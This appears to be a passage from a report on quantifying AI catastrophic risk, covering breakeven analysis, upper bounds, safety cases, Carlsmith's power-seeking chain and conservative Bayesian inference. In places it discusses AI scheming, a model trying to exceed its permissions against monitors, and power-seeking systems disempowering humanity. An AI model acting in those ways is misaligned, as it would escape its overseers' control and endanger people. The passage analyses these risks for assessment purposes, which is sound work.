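If a reader puts X's tail probability at one in a million, that is 200 times the break-even probability b, so her score for X is 40 × 201, or 8,040. A reader who puts it at one in 10 billion gets 40.8 and can concentrate on ordinary harm. A reader who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the assessor does can divide b by ten. The sampling error carries over to b, giving X a range of about 3.6 to 6.8 in a billion.

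Governments use a similar method when they can't put a value on everything a regulation would achieve. They work out how large the unquantified benefits would have to be to justify the costs. Sunstein, a legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls this breakeven analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). One of his examples is a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation's main estimates were $546 million to $620 million for the costs and $265 million to $396 million for the benefits it could quantify. For the rule to break even, the remaining benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. People could then argue about whether they were worth that much, given that they included sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having killed their own child.

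Sunstein recommends looking for upper or lower bounds on the missing value, or for comparable cases where someone has already assigned a value. If neither is available, he asks the agency to say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs, which he calls "conditional justification". For the diagnostic model in the previous section, the condition is that its release adds less than 575 in a billion to the yearly chance of extinction. Two officials who disagree about the added risk can use this threshold to tell whether their disagreement affects the decision, though not which of them is right. If their estimates are one in ten million and one in a billion, both can approve the model despite differing by a factor of a hundred.

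### How readers may treat the two figures

When a precise count of ordinary harm appears next to a rough opinion about catastrophic risk, people may treat the count as the whole result. Something like this happened at BP's refineries in the United States. In March 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries in the years before the review, and had wrongly taken this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of major accidents.

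Most personal injuries at work come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions have other causes, such as corrosion, leaks and failed equipment, so a company can reduce injuries without making explosions less likely. Similarly, AI developers could reduce wrong medical answers and mistakenly take the improvement as evidence against catastrophe.

BP tracked injuries while neglecting major accidents, which is a reason to publish a second figure. But printing both figures doesn't guarantee that readers will give each enough weight. Assessors can help by never releasing the ordinary-harm figure alone and by not overstating what it shows. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a test result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and listing the risks that a benchmark doesn't cover. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed specified such gaps.

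Another objection is that the two figures are not independent, because some ordinary failures are precursors of catastrophe. This doesn't make either figure wrong, since expected values add whether or not the events are related, but new evidence about one figure may require a change in the other. If X tries to exceed its permissions twice as often and monitors block every attempt, its ordinary toll stays at 40 but its tail probability may have to rise. Fewer wrong medical answers would lower X's toll but might leave its tail probability unchanged. Assessors should say which ordinary failures they treat as evidence about catastrophe.

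Decision-makers may add the two figures back together. To some extent they have to, because choosing between two options implies a rate of exchange between ordinary harm and catastrophic risk, even if nobody calculates it. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce risk curves to single numbers, but warn that this loses much information. They wonder whether it would be better to show people the curves for two designs and ask if the safer one is worth its extra cost.

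Reporting the two figures separately lets a buyer combine them herself, so she can apply her own view of extinction risk to both assistants instead of unknowingly comparing one assessor's view with another's.

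## Putting an explicit upper bound on the catastrophic probability

Reporting two figures separately leaves the second one as disputed as before, because it is still one assessor's opinion about extinction. An assessor who can't defend a single value for the tail probability may still be able to defend a ceiling. She might not know whether X's yearly chance of causing extinction is one in a billion or one in ten million, but have good reasons to think it is below one in a million. If she publishes that upper bound, u, with her reasons, the expected-harm score becomes a range:

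B ≤ Score ≤ B + uS

With a bound of one in a million, X scores between 40 and 8,040, and Y scores between 400 and 8,400.

If the two assistants have the same tail probability, Y is worse by 360 deaths at every value that probability could take. The assessor should publish this difference as well as the ranges, because the ranges overlap almost completely and a reader who saw only them might think that nobody can tell which assistant is better.

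If the tail probabilities may differ, the overlap matters, because X could be near the top of its range while Y is near the bottom. X's highest possible score is below Y's lowest only if 40 + uS is less than 400, which requires a bound on X's tail probability of less than 4.5 in 100 million. The comparison requires no bound on Y's tail probability, because Y's ordinary harm alone gives it a score of 400.

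Assessors can agree on an upper bound more easily than on an estimate. If one assessor thinks X's tail probability is one in a billion and another thinks it is one in ten million, their scores for X are 48 and 840, but both can accept a bound of one in a million. A third assessor who thinks the probability is one in a thousand will reject that bound unless given an argument for it.

### Arguments from missing capabilities

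A developer can present such an argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) names three types of argument in AI safety cases. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that it wouldn't try. METR relied mainly on an inability argument when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

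An argument that a model is unable to do something can cover any amount of use. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) compares the claim that a safety system rarely fails with the claim that it never will. To be 99 percent sure of no failures in 100 uses, an engineer needs the chance of failure per use to be about 1 in 10,000, and for 10,000 uses it has to be about 1 in a million. But an engineer who is 99 percent sure that the system has no faults can be 99 percent sure that it will survive any number of uses. Similarly, a model that can't do something still won't be able to do it after a billion more conversations.

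Zhao and colleagues think that when software is so simple that its designers could have got everything right, people may find it easier to believe that it is perfect than that it is extremely reliable. Large language models are not that simple, and an assessor usually has to infer that a model lacks an ability from testers' failure to find it, though the testers may have missed it.

The claim also has to be very strong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, even with further training or new tools. The paper's example of a control argument is about a system that could cause serious harm. It depends on three claims, which are that restrictions prevent this harm, that nobody will modify the system to use its dangerous abilities, and that nobody will steal its weights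 (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). If each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 3 in 1,000.

A model that lacks the ability in question might still cause a catastrophe in a way that doesn't require it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticises an argument that harm from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, is impossible unless the model has stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). The argument doesn't prove that every route to harm requires both. Engineers in other safety-critical fields usually list the hazards and routes first, then argue about each one. The complete safety case eventually used this approach too, and added controls.

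Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant or aircraft might fail, but can't do the same for systems with general abilities working in open-ended settings. An upper bound for such systems therefore needs an allowance for routes to extinction that nobody has listed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that testers missed a dangerous ability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if they did, and at most a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction by any other route, the bound is 1.1 in a million.

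### What a chain of steps exposes

Another way to construct a bound is to divide the catastrophe into steps and bound the probability of each. The best-known example of this approach for AI, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, but does not bound it. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect the world. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

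| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
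| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The outcome he estimates is broader than extinction, since disempowered people might survive, so an assessor can't simply multiply the 5 percent by eight billion deaths.

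Someone who now regards the first step as certain can replace 65 percent with 100, which raises the total to about 8 percent.

Carlsmith also gives a shorter version with three steps: the systems will be possible (65 percent), safe ones will be much harder to build (35 percent), and unsafe ones will disempower humanity (20 percent). Together these give about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares puts the same steps at about 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gives 77 percent. The two differ by a factor of only 1.3 on the first step, but by 2.7 on the second and almost 5 on the third. They would therefore gain little by arguing about the pace of AI progress.

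Splitting the estimate into a chain of steps doesn't make the total more stable. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain can mislead. People may fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can reach at most 73 percent with three steps and 35 percent with ten. Compressing the argument into fewer steps risks the opposite error, because it can hide how many things have to happen. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates downwards, because it asks how catastrophe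 might happen instead of how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

The most serious problem with treating the chain's result as an upper bound is that catastrophe can also happen without all the steps. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for other scenarios. To get an upper bound from a chain, an assessor has to use an upper bound for each step and add an allowance for every other route to catastrophe.

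Using ceilings instead of estimates makes a large difference. In an earlier example, an assessor multiplied 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 to get a tail probability of one in a million for X. If he is sure only that these figures are at most 3 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, his upper bound is 150 in a million, and X's score could be anything from 40 to about 1.2 million. If he is only 95 percent confident in each ceiling, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent, and he still has to decide how to account for it.

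### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers faced the same question when British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The original plan required the software in its main protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler backup system. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that people at one stage seemed to reason that being fairly confident in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

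Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to find out when this reasoning is valid. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to have a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. In the conservative method, she states only that she has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is no higher than y. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the worst of them.

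In the worst case, the probability of failure is exactly y whenever her belief is right, and failure is certain whenever it is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If she is 99 percent sure that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001. The upper bound is then 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1 percent. This is about eleven times 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from her 1 percent doubt. Even if she were 99 percent sure that failure was impossible, the upper bound would still be 1 percent.

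The reasoning at Sizewell, which treated 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, was therefore valid only for an assessor at least 99.91 percent sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure. An expected-harm score requires far more confidence. If failure means extinction, a bound of 1.1 percent allows 88 million expected deaths, about 80 million of which come from the assessor's doubt. To reach a bound of one in a million, that doubt must be less than one in a million, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities.

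Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too conservative to be useful by itself, but tests without failures can improve the result quickly. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure for assessors who start out 90 or 99 percent sure that it is below 0.05 percent.

| Clean tests | 90% sure at the start | 99% sure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
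| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The first few tests help so much because a system that always failed would have failed at once. But no number of clean tests can bring the worst case below 0.05 percent, because the assessor has not said how likely lower values are. To get below that, she has to state another belief before testing. Suppose the assessor who was 99 percent sure also gives the software a 90 percent chance of having no faults. After 1,000 clean tests, her worst case is about 0.003 percent. If she had given it only a 10 percent chance, her worst case after the same tests would be 0.042 percent.

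Few tests of this kind are available for extinction. If the yearly risk is constant and each year of use counts as one test, ten clean years lower the 1.1 percent bound to about 0.14 percent. More clean years can't lower it below 0.1 percent, which still allows eight million expected deaths a year. If the assessor's doubt is about situations that have never arisen, clean years may not reduce that doubt.

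*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who state several beliefs and to tests that include failures. In one example, software must have a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests to conclude that it does. An assessor who commits to only three probabilities from that prior, and assumes the worst about everything else, needs about 39,000 to 47,000.

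If the assessor has divided the possible failure probabilities into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. Salako and Muhammad don't consider this too conservative, because an assessor who has specified so little has given no reason to rule out the worst case. With at least three ranges, the assessor can still reach a useful conclusion after a failure. But Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that, for extremely high reliability, even a partial prior will strongly influence the result.

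All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In the most extreme case the paper allows, every test has the same result as the first, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one. Tests of an AI model that all share a blind spot come close to this case.

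### Arguments that may be flawed

The worst-case formula assumes that failure is certain if the assessor's belief is wrong. That is usually too pessimistic, since a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a more general formula. Let C be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one. These two cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add up to the total:

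P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report provides only P(C | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If we set P(C | A) to y, P(not A) to x and P(C | not A) to 1, we get x + y − xy again.

In the main example that Ord and colleagues give, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even then the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000. The total is

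0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be that the argument was wrong.

If the report were about assistant X, a reader who took it at face value would give X a score of 48. Allowing for a flaw raises the score to about 8,050. The total probability of catastrophe is then about 200 times X's break-even probability of 5 in a billion. With the other figures unchanged, it would fall to the break-even level only if the chance of a flaw were no more than about 4 in a million.

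Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many papers with serious errors are never retracted. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

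"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which helps to keep the planet warm. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was about twice the top of their predicted range. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. An argument about AI and extinction has no established theory behind it, so it probably has a higher chance of being flawed than an argument in physics.

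### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a form of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, physicists used this reasoning to calculate that the chance of producing dangerous strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each of the roughly 30 steps in their calculation had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

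The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety case. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used three arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or others like them would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers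 can still see.

The analysis gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the analysis's authors mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk. If the argument had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, that chance would be more than 10^28 times the stated risk.

Ord and colleagues then calculated how unlikely disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The world population was about 6.5 billion, so if society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They could find no plausible figures that met the limit without a substantial further argument, and concluded that the safety report should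 not settle the question.

Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Their own argument might also be flawed, but even if it had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise to about one in ten million.

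They also accept that no argument can remove all doubt, but a second, independent argument can greatly reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk is then about 2 in a billion, which is below X's break-even probability. But if the second argument is flawed in one of every ten cases where the first is, the total risk is about 100 in a billion, and X's tail term is about 800 deaths. Arguments about one AI model often share assumptions, as Anthropic's do, so the higher figure is probably more realistic.

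The hardest quantity to estimate is P(C | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what value to use, even for colliders. For an AI system, the value depends on how dangerous an assessor thought such systems were before reading the argument. In the original example, an optimist who puts it at one in a million gets a total probability of 2 in a billion, while a pessimist who puts it at 1 in 10 gets 1 in 10,000. Their bounds differ by a factor of 50,000 even if they agree about every part of the safety argument.

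### A limit to pass or fail

If bounds depend so heavily on prior judgement, publishing a range may not achieve much. Readers are likely to treat the top of the range as the score, so a bound of one in a million would give X a score of 8,040, just as an estimate of one in a million did. The score would also depend on the assessor's caution. Two assessors with the same best guess could set bounds of one in a million and 1 in 10,000, putting the tops of their ranges at 8,040 and about 800,000. A developer would then have a reason to hire the assessor who admits less doubt.

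This is a good objection to adding a bound to ordinary harm, but a regulator can use the bound separately. She can set a limit, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction, and require developers to show that their systems are below it. Buyers can then choose among the systems that pass by comparing their ordinary harm. If one assessor's bound for X is one in a billion and another's is one in a million, X passes either way, even though the two score ranges have maximums of 48 and 8,040. The disagreement changes the result only when the limit falls between the two bounds.

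Salako and Muhammad similarly describe conservative inference as deciding whether to accept or reject a system after considering the worst case. Ord and colleagues also used a limit when they asked whether the collider's risk was acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that aviation and the British nuclear industry have numerical limits of this kind, while developers of advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability, because the framework gave no probability for any of the specific risks.

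A limit also has drawbacks. It ignores differences between the systems that pass. One might have a tail probability of 1 in a billion and another 9 in a million, a difference of about 72,000 expected deaths a year. The regulator also has to allow for the combined risk, which could be close to 1 in 1,000 a year if a hundred systems pass just below the limit.

The regulator could set a stricter limit, but developers may be unable to show that they meet it. A limit of 5 in a billion would keep X's tail term no larger than its ordinary harm. But with the figures in Ord and colleagues' example, a single argument can't support a bound below about one in a million, however low its stated probability. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is easier to meet, but it allows up to 80,000 expected deaths a year from one system.

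Rejecting a system can take much less work than approving one. The probability of any single route to extinction is a lower bound on the total risk, so a regulator who finds one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can refuse approval without examining the others. If she finds no such route, the developer still has to show that the combined probability of all routes is below the limit. If a system fails only because the evidence is too weak, she should say so, since this is different from finding the system dangerous.

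Aviation regulators have long used a limit that nobody can verify by testing in advance. They approve flight-control software largely because of how its developers designed and checked it, and only later use can confirm that it meets the limit. By 2013, the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made about 80 million flights, and Zhao and colleagues report that the flight-control systems of Airbus fleets had apparently had no critical failures. If an accident could cause extinction, a regulator can't approve a system provisionally and correct the mistake afterward, so the argument for the bound has to be good enough before release.
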